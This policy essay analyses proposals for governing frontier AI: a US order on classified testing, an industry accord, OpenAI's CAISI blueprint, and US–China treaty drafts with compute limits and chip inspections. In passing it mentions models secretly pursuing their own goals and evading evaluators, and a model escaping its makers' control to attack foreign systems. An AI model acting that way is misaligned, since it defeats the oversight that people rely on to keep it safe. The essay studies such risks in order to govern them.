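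The strongest action of the year came from outside the framework. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to tell Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It apparently did so after another company warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions. The Brennan Center noted that the classified tests could not have begun by then. The order gives Commerce only an advisory role in those tests, yet the department acted as a gatekeeper before the NSA could finish an evaluation. The order's voluntary wording therefore limits what officials can do under the order but does not limit their other powers.

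### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, since Trump had ordered officials to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, did not sign.

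Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

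No government agency has a role in any of the layers. The Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves. This resembles the voluntary standards Karnofsky proposed in 2023 and has the same weakness, which is that a company may look for a lenient auditor. The signatories accept that governments might later turn the measures into law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page document as a shift to a lighter approach than the June order, and Trump called it self-policing. On paper, though, the Accord covers more dangers than the order, because it includes biological and chemical threats and misaligned behaviour.

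Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies. The Force is to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Clayton's job also includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The Force could therefore direct the response to a dangerous model. But a coordinating role does not let it command agencies, and the published descriptions give Clayton no power of his own to halt a model.

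Other departments have started to organise around the Force. On 5 November the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its targets as foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters. All of these would steal or misuse AI, so the task force does little about an American company whose model is dangerous by itself.

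### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal regulation, on the day Trump signed his order. The plan would make CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety, with a permanent basis in law and a director who reports to a cabinet-level official. The security agencies would lend it staff, data and classified computers.

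OpenAI argues that the United States will need a trusted institution to evaluate frontier AI, monitor new risks and give policymakers independent technical advice. It wants CAISI to become that institution, but does not explain why a civilian body should lead instead of a security agency. CAISI had already tested companies' models, and OpenAI also wants it to coordinate with international partners. OpenAI considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, the most urgent subject for CAISI to study, and says officials have little idea how far it has progressed.

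| | Order of June 2026 | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA director deciding which models are covered | CAISI |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Compulsory before public release for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready |
| What the tests measure | Cyber abilities | Frontier abilities in general, safeguards and the remaining risk |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
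| What the public learns | Not specified, and the benchmarks are classified | The findings, and how the developer responded to them |
| If the tests run late | Not specified | The developer may release the model without penalty |

OpenAI's plan would also require regular assessments by CAISI-certified outside organisations. These assessments would cover highly capable models that a company uses only internally, which would fill the gap Kasten described.

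The plan is less firm about decisions. OpenAI writes that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI. Yet CAISI could only recommend changes to a model, and the developer would still decide whether to release it. If CAISI found a model dangerous and the developer disagreed, the government would need another law or another agency to stop the release. The rule about late tests is another weakness, because Congress could in effect suspend the requirement by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI has an obvious interest in both provisions and in its proposal that federal law override state laws on the same risks. It does have a fair reason for starting cautiously, since a new institution with too few experts could hold up harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

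A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published that same week, would go further. It would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it license private auditors to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate to prevent a catastrophe. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final version would require companies to do what the auditors considered necessary. This would make the auditors the gatekeepers, supervised by a civilian agency. According to the newsletter, the bill would probably fail because Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a success before the November elections and some Republican leaders were also sceptical.

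### The case for security agencies

The danger of a hacking tool depends on what it would be used against. A model that can break into an old type of server matters a great deal if power stations still use those servers, but hardly at all if nobody does. Security agencies know which systems are exposed, what foreign hackers can already do and which states are trying to steal the models. Much of this is classified, so a civilian evaluator working from public information could badly misjudge a test result.

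The agencies also have practical advantages. They already employ people who break into networks, and they have secure computers for running dangerous models. They can privately warn the operators of vulnerable systems. If a model is already doing harm, they can join the response the same day, while a standards body would first have to find someone with the authority to act. The cryptography findings in December show why speed and discretion matter. If the companies' discoveries had been more serious, naming the affected systems before anyone had replaced them would have helped attackers.

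However, the government has weakened some of the agencies it now relies on. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, and the NSA went through a political purge of its leaders in 2025. Skill at hacking is also different from skill at judging whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, so an agency that excels at hacking could still miss a model like Agent-4.

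Classified knowledge is a good reason to involve security agencies, but not to put them in charge, because a civilian body can borrow their experts. The TRAINS Taskforce, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, already includes specialists from the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, under CAISI's leadership. Authority is a better argument for putting a security agency in charge, because companies and other departments may take an NSA warning more seriously, although Congress could give a civilian body authority too.

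### What secrecy hides

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, thought the June order was a mistake. In remarks that Transformer quotes, he argued that it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". He also called it egregious to classify the details of a supposedly voluntary system.

The order expressly rules out licensing, which contradicts the first charge. But Ball argues that once an agency has a threshold, a set of tests and regular access to unreleased models, a short law or a threatening phone call would be enough to make its approval compulsory. His complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. A company that cannot see the rules has difficulty contesting a decision, and outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its maker had allies in the White House.

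Secrecy also hides mistakes in the tests. On 1 December the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an experiment in which AI models attacked a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newer Astra model typically needed about 15 hours and $168. Readers can discount results that would otherwise look alarming because, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI also reported that nobody was defending the network, that it had switched off the models' safeguards, and that a misconfigured router had given them a better starting position than AISI intended. If a classified test had the same fault, only a few officials could notice it.

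AISI did this with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency, so working with such agencies does not have to prevent publication. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, made a similar compromise after testing Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. All four produced largely viable plans for terrorist attacks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that the office published the findings but left out the prompts and the recipes.

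Some of Trump's own party wanted more openness. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's "world-class" expertise but asked the officials to let CAISI publish again where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and show businesses the security flaws in Chinese models. The most sensible division of labour seems to be for the NSA to keep vulnerabilities and intelligence secret while CAISI publishes its general methods, thresholds and results.

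### A regulator that is also a customer

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises them the most advanced systems, and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies. The NSA already had such a partnership. Platformer reported that the agency had used Mythos to search for flaws in Microsoft's products, and Transformer relayed reports that it was also using the model for offensive cyber operations, possibly with Anthropic staff inside the agency.

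This makes the NSA a knowledgeable evaluator, but it also gives the agency a conflict of interest. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computers is both a danger to the public and a valuable tool for the NSA. The agency might want to keep a flaw secret in order to exploit it, or approve a risky model because its own staff rely on it. Clymer's proposal that Magma should sell software to the government has the same drawback.

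A government that buys AI models can also punish the companies that supply them. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, so courts can still check such decisions. But if the government had cited a failed classified test instead, Anthropic would have found it much harder to prove that the contract terms were the real motive. Officials could also cite a failed classified test to block a model whose answers they disliked politically.

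The worst outcome would be a government monopoly on the strongest AI. Officials could declare a model too dangerous for the public, keep using it themselves and decide which companies may have it. The public would lose the model's benefits, and the government would gain the kind of private advantage over its citizens that the committee in *AI 2027* has. The June order falls far short of this, because it gives the agencies at most 30 days and leaves the decision to release with the developer. But it gives officials a part in choosing the first outside users. Transformer also reported that senior officials had discussed taking shares in the big AI companies, which might make the state evaluator, customer and part-owner of the same firm.

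Dividing these jobs would reduce the danger. Congress could bar the office that tests a model from using it in operations, publish the threshold for restricting a release, and let companies appeal to a court with access to the classified evidence. Congress would also have to enforce those rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which makes hearings more likely, but a president could still veto a bill.

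### Companies in other countries

A national agency can do some of the IAIA's work at home, where it has legal authority, but it has much less power over dangerous projects abroad. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found serious security flaws, but anyone could already download those models. The IAIA would want to inspect models that companies are still training. A Chinese developer has good reason to refuse the NSA that access, because it would be showing its best work to a foreign intelligence service that looks for weaknesses to exploit. American companies would refuse a Chinese agency for the same reason.

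The US government can also put pressure on foreign developers by restricting the sale of advanced chips, as OpenAI's blueprint recommends, or by using sanctions and cyberattacks. These measures may slow a project down, but they don't reveal whether it is safe, and they make it harder to get inspectors admitted later.

Even friendly countries have reasons for caution. The Commerce Department's June directive applied to all foreign nationals, so British and Japanese engineers lost access too. One stated purpose of Trump's order is to strengthen America's "global AI dominance". A foreign government might accept an NSA warning about a software flaw, which its own experts can check, but still doubt an NSA finding that a foreign competitor's model was too dangerous to release.

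Britain's AISI comes closer to what Karnofsky had in mind. It has tested OpenAI's models, switched off their safeguards and published the results, including some that were awkward for the company. But it depends on the company's cooperation, as the nonprofit version of the IAIA would, and OpenAI is based in the United States, a close ally of Britain. Nothing in AISI's experience suggests that a Chinese company would agree to the same arrangement.

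Rival states could instead each test their own companies and exchange the results. OpenAI hopes that the growing network of AI safety institutes will develop shared methods, so that governments can eventually assess whether others are applying the safeguards they agreed to. Civilian bodies that publish their methods have a considerable advantage over security agencies in this role. If the NSA reported that an American model had passed a classified test, Beijing could not know what the test was or whether the NSA had run it honestly.

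## Agreements between states and the bodies that would run them

If the United States and China can't rely on each other's test results, they could agree on common rules and let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Several plans include an international body to help with this. Karnofsky's International AI Agency (IAIA) would advise governments and get its influence from its experts. In the newer plans, governments first negotiate a deal, and the body then keeps records, organises inspections and carries out what they agreed.

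Proposals for an international agency multiplied in 2023. In May, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In July, Lewis Ho and colleagues compared four possible institutions: one to build scientific consensus, one to set standards, one to spread access to AI and one to do safety research. In August, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested certifying countries instead of companies. Members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, giving governments a commercial reason to join.

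*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and three co-authors published in October 2024, starts with a 20-year ban on superintelligence. Governments would also set up a commission to oversee the rules, a joint laboratory for advanced research, and a tribunal. The tribunal is the most unusual part, because a state accused of breaking the rules could argue its case there. Karnofsky's agency could criticise a project or recommend closing it, but he described no way to appeal.

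### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement, with commentary on most of its articles. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that nobody knows how to align superintelligence and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

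They want a worldwide agreement because smaller ones would gain little time. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft limits the computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

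| Computation used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer must report the run in advance, get approval and use only techniques from an official list |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Prohibited |

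The upper limit is lower than the amount of training compute some companies were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

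To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Under favourable conditions, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Secretly linking many small clusters could be faster, so the draft also bans research into ways of training models outside monitored facilities.

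States would have 120 days to find all their larger clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities where necessary. Private owners would keep their chips. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of an operator's declared computations. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

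Limits on computation would not be enough by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. Almost anyone could then train a model as good as those the draft now prohibits. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and it restricts work on better AI chips. Researchers could still work on narrower systems, such as those that diagnose diseases or discover drugs.

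### Who would run the agreement

A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of keeping the register of chips, setting standards for inspections, maintaining the list of permitted techniques and defining the boundaries of banned research. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would appoint the body's director-general for four years and could remove them earlier. Council members would also fund the body, and each could veto its decisions.

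The technical body has more formal power than a nonprofit IAIA but less independence. It can order a developer to pause a worrying training run, but only while two governments continue to consent. Inspectors from both countries must also give written approval for every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The director-general can act alone in an emergency, for example by lowering the limits on training, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments accept it.

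This makes the body safer for the two powers to create, since neither has to fear that foreign experts will overrule it. It also means the body can do little when the two powers disagree, which is most serious for challenge inspections, or visits to sites where cheating is suspected. Once the council calls for an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and it can receive up to 20 a year. But the council decides by consensus, so if China suspects a secret American project, the United States can block the inspection.

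Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a stronger rule. A challenge inspection requested under the convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. But governments have been so reluctant to use the procedure that none requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The draft has other ways to catch cheating. The United States and China each run their own verification effort, using satellites and intelligence agencies, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both. Members must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A government that vetoed an inspection of its own site would at least make the other more suspicious. The other government could then take what the draft calls protective action, but the two would be back to threatening each other.

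### States outside the agreement

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines to make them, to states that refuse to join, and would need authorisation to sell those states other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres. A state that joined could keep its AI chips and buy more, so joining would benefit a country that wants AI but has no hope of leading the field.

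If a non-member tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. Members could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft requires every member to support reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not to obstruct them. A country might therefore face sanctions or sabotage for breaking rules it never accepted. Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.

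Most members would not have a vote on the council either, although the council could add countries or invite them to its discussions. It seems hard to persuade a country like India to accept this. Taiwan is an even harder case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

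### What the draft would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues think this danger is smaller than the danger of staying on the present course, which might leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence.

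Scher and colleagues also chose to let the world keep its AI chips. This preserves the benefits of existing models, but a country that left the agreement could use its chips to start a large training run almost at once. Destroying the chips and the factories might give other states a decade or more to respond, but Scher and colleagues think monitoring makes such a drastic step unnecessary.

Delay could also make the agreement harder to verify. The draft mainly controls training, because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That judgement is now more than a year old, and OpenAI has since called AI that speeds up AI development the most urgent subject for American government testers to study. If models become good enough to do AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people use them for, which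 is more difficult and more intrusive.

The draft allows governments to lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have years of proven success and there is wide agreement that their methods work. Scher and colleagues accept that no government currently has the political will to sign the full agreement, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and confidence.

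### The deal in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, also depends on a bargain between the United States and China, but it allows AI to keep improving during the ten-year delay to superintelligence.

The deal is supposed to work even if neither side trusts the other. *Introducing Plan A* explains how the two governments get control of the chips, and critics of the plan describe the threat that holds the deal together:

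1. The governments take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories can make them, nearly all of them in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. Inspectors make sure that the factories sell only to licensed customers.
2. The governments find the existing chips, until both sides know where they all are and know that the other side knows too.
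3. All of these chips go into secure data centres that both sides can audit.
4. Each country makes its data centres vulnerable to the other. If one side breaks the deal, the other can destroy its computing power, knowing that its own will probably be destroyed in return. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Friedman notes that the plan would even put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

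The countries in the deal form a Consortium, which steers how AI develops. It decides that the models it releases to the public should be bad at AI research, checks what robots are doing, and at one point pauses progress. Improvements come mostly from using more chips, and the Consortium tries to hold back better algorithms because they are harder for inspectors to notice than extra chips.

The slowdown would still feel extremely fast to most people. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Scher and colleagues would regard this as far too risky, because AI is still becoming more capable. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who worked on the scenario at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, suggested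 that governments could instead tightly restrict the supply of computing power and let research on algorithms continue. The commenter thought this might provide another 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Commenters also disagreed about whether research should be published. One argued that the plan fails unless governments stop researchers from publishing, because somebody will probably find an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Another pointed out that secrecy would not remove this danger, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in a data centre hidden from the other. Research is public in the scenario, partly so that outsiders can judge the risks.

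### The dispute over continual learning

In the story, in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning on the job from fairly small amounts of data. The deal makes research public, so experts worldwide soon hear about it. The technique could be very profitable, but it would also undermine companies' evidence that their models are safe. That evidence comes from tests done before release, and a model that keeps learning might later gain dangerous abilities that nobody tested for. The technique would also help anyone running a secret project.

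Chinese regulators think the technique is acceptable, but American regulators and independent risk assessors want to ban it. When they can't agree, the American president calls Xi Jinping, and the two leaders bargain, yell and threaten each other. Xi eventually agrees to a ban as long as the United States adopts one too, and the regulators work out the details. Over time, the countries ban whatever a majority of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

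The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the agreement is incomplete because the plan explains in detail how each side can see and destroy the other's chips, but not how the two should decide what the chips may be used for. It asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" in place of a procedure for deciding this, and draws a comparison with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to produce different results from a contest of strength.

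Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and that he still preferred what it chose. He invited the critic to suggest something better and offered to adopt it if it worked. He also argued that even a loose arrangement, in which countries share information and decide case by case, would be much better than the current situation.

He may be right about that, but it only partly answers the objection. The critic mainly worries that governments won't sign, because a Chinese or American leader would have to put much of the national economy at a rival's mercy without knowing what would happen in the next disagreement. The critic also thinks the procedure is missing because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa.

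Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers may use only techniques on an official list in training runs above 10²² FLOP, and either government can keep a technique off the list. The procedure does not need to break ties, because a disputed technique stays prohibited in those runs. Continual learning, for example, would not be on the list at first, so developers could not use it in larger runs until both governments agreed. One drawback is that the United States could block a safe Chinese technique just to stop a Chinese company from gaining an advantage.

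An agency like the IAIA could have made that kind of abuse harder to hide. Its experts could have tested the company's system and published how weeks of learning affected the model's safety. They might also have found a compromise, such as allowing the technique only in models without internet access. Xi might have found it easier to accept a neutral finding than to give in to American threats. The agency couldn't have forced either president to follow its advice, and its experts might have disagreed about the evidence. But the presidents would at least have argued about a specific finding, instead of each relying on regulators the other distrusted.

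| | IAIA backed by a treaty | Draft by Scher and colleagues | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Find and stop dangerous projects | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Delay superintelligence until 2040 |
| Who inspects | The agency | The technical body and both powers | Auditors from both powers |
| Who decides | The agency advises or gives orders, and states enforce them | The United States and China, by consensus | Governments, by bargaining |
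| If the two powers disagree | The agency can still publish its own findings | Most changes fail, and new techniques stay off the list | They negotiate under the threat of destroying each other's chips |

### Whether the threat would hold

The threat to destroy computing power resembles nuclear deterrence, but a dangerous AI project is harder to recognise than a nuclear launch. Radar can detect a launch, and each side knows the other can see it. The critic imagines a nuclear standoff in which the only warning comes from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. A government might then destroy the other's data centres by mistake, or do nothing while a real danger grew.

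Governments might also use the threat for unrelated reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by provoking a round of destruction that damaged both countries. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president would use the threat in a quarrel about something else. Friedman also doubts that deliberately making infrastructure vulnerable would produce stability.

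China might not want the deal. The scenario assumes that China will be far enough behind by 2029 to fear losing everything. The critic estimated that American models were perhaps eight months ahead in 2026, but noted that China leads in many other fields, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. Kokotajlo conceded that China would have less reason to agree if it caught up or failed to see how dangerous a small gap was. But he thought the United States would then have more reason to agree, since the side falling behind usually benefits most from a truce. A deal is probably most likely when neither government is confident of winning.

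Other countries would also have to cooperate. The AI Futures Project expects worldwide participation to be "surprisingly easy", but Friedman argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union all have something the deal requires and would demand concessions in return, perhaps security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits. Canada and Mongolia would also want a say before they accepted data centres that a foreign power might destroy. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic because they think the two leading powers together could attract or pressure nearly every other country. The two governments would still have to use some of their influence in each of these negotiations.

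### Whether the Consortium would choose well

Critics also accuse the scenario of selective optimism, because the Consortium keeps making the choices its authors would make, such as pausing when they think it should and holding back research they consider dangerous. Bargaining between powerful governments does not reliably produce wise decisions, and a government might back a dangerous technique because its own companies invented it. One critic thinks the authors expect China's leaders to come to share their view of AI, and that similar expectations made some predictions in *AI 2027* less accurate.

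Some of this criticism doesn't apply, because a recommendation can reasonably show people making good decisions. But governments would also need to know how the deal would perform if some decisions were bad, and the scenario is less useful for that. For example, if the two presidents had approved continual learning in 2031, every company would then have known how to build AI that learns on the job, and banning it later would have been much harder.

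An online reply quoted in the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* defends the plan's Consortium of many governments partly because some of them would be real democracies. It argues that the plan's transparency rules would help protect them from leaders who tried to use AI to seize power. The critic doubts that China would give these democracies much influence, as they might outvote it. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem only because nobody can outvote China or the United States.

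### Surveillance

Many readers were alarmed by how much the two governments in *AI 2040* could learn about people and businesses. Inspectors would have physical access to the data centres where nearly all AI runs, and could in principle read what people ask it. By the 2030s in the scenario, most businesses and many individuals rely on AI for advice, so their questions would reveal a great deal about them.

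The plan reserves some computing power for private use, with a guarantee that nobody stores what users write. According to the critic, the worldwide limits are 100,000 H100-equivalents for fully private use, 100 million for use with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion for use with no guarantee. At those limits, about a thousandth of the world's computing power would have the weaker guarantee and a millionth would be fully private. The plan would also stop companies from releasing new advanced models that people can download and run themselves.

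Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work fairly well without the ban on downloadable models and with much more private use. He also thinks surveillance would be worse under most alternatives. In a race, fewer companies and countries would have the best AI, and the public would know less about how they used it. In his view, a complete shutdown is the only alternative that could seriously be called less frightening.

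Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that calling chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" is an exaggeration, citing inspections that Americans already accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and companies can't slaughter animals for meat unless a government inspector is present.

Those examples justify inspecting data centres better than they justify reading conversations. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns about the reactor but very little about the people who use its electricity. The inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft are closer to this kind, because inspectors would mainly need to know whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips, so operators could use cables too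 slow for practical training, and inspectors would not have to read anything. This works only while existing models are harmless to run, so a later agreement would probably require more surveillance than an early one.

Governments might also abandon the privacy rules once they had the access they wanted. One commenter argued that every plan that avoids concentrating power has a nearly identical version that concentrates it in the hands of whoever carries out the plan, and that those people would prefer that version. Kokotajlo accepted that the two governments could switch to a more authoritarian arrangement, but said the same was true of the other plans. This risk is a good reason to build privacy protections into the equipment as far as possible, for example by giving inspectors devices that report only what kind of computation is running.

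### What inspectors could verify

Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could monitor how chips are used, citing a 2025 study by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford. In their own commentary, Scher and colleagues distinguish carefully between what looks possible now and what does not.

| Task | How workable Scher and colleagues think it is |
|---|---|
| Finding a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents | Easy, because of its size and power use |
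| Finding one with 10,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| Finding one with 1,000 | Unclear |
| Finding one with fewer than 100 | Possibly quite difficult |
| Tracking new AI chips | Feasible, because few factories make them |
| Checking that chips are not training a large model | Feasible with inspectors on site |
| Checking this remotely | Perhaps two to five years of development away |
| Detecting a small group doing banned research | Very difficult |

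Inspectors would therefore be most effective at monitoring very large projects, which also have the greatest need for chips. They would find it harder to enforce the draft's limit of 16 chips. To find clusters that small, governments would have to search sales records, interview technicians and rely on whistleblowers. A country with an honest and capable police force might find them, but the draft also has to work in countries where officials are poorly trained or the government itself is hiding the chips.

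Even if inspectors found almost all of the world's AI chips, the number they missed could still be dangerous. Suppose the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them. The missing 1% would be 200,000 chips, enough for two very large data centres. They would be less dangerous if they were scattered among thousands of owners, so inspectors need to know how the missing chips are distributed as well as how many there are. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about the number of unmonitored chips when they reject the idea of monitoring only new ones.

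Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to building the most advanced models. Governments could interview these people and notice if many of them suddenly left for a military laboratory. But a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. If the approach succeeded, it might need so few chips that the rest of the inspection system would be of little use.

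In another 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues found that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. A state that defeated one method might still be caught by another. However, engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested some of the devices. Governments could pay for that work now without agreeing on any limits, which would give them more choices if they later wanted a deal.

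### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun discussing much smaller steps on AI. Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

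On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported his warning that neither side should have illusions about their differences. He said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

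Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

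This goes somewhat further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither account mentions a way to check whether the other side is complying, and checking would be extremely difficult with military software. It is also unclear whether the new dialogue held a session in November separate from the leaders' meeting.

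An alert channel and an exchange of testing methods are the sort of confidence-building steps Scher and colleagues would begin with, and they could also be useful on their own. If an American model escaped its makers' control and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. Officials who had already compared testing methods would be better prepared for a dispute like the one over continual learning.

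Neither government has moved towards the rest of the agreement. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi has called for more international cooperation but has also promoted open-source AI, which anyone can download and which would be hard to control under either plan. Xi and Trump expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

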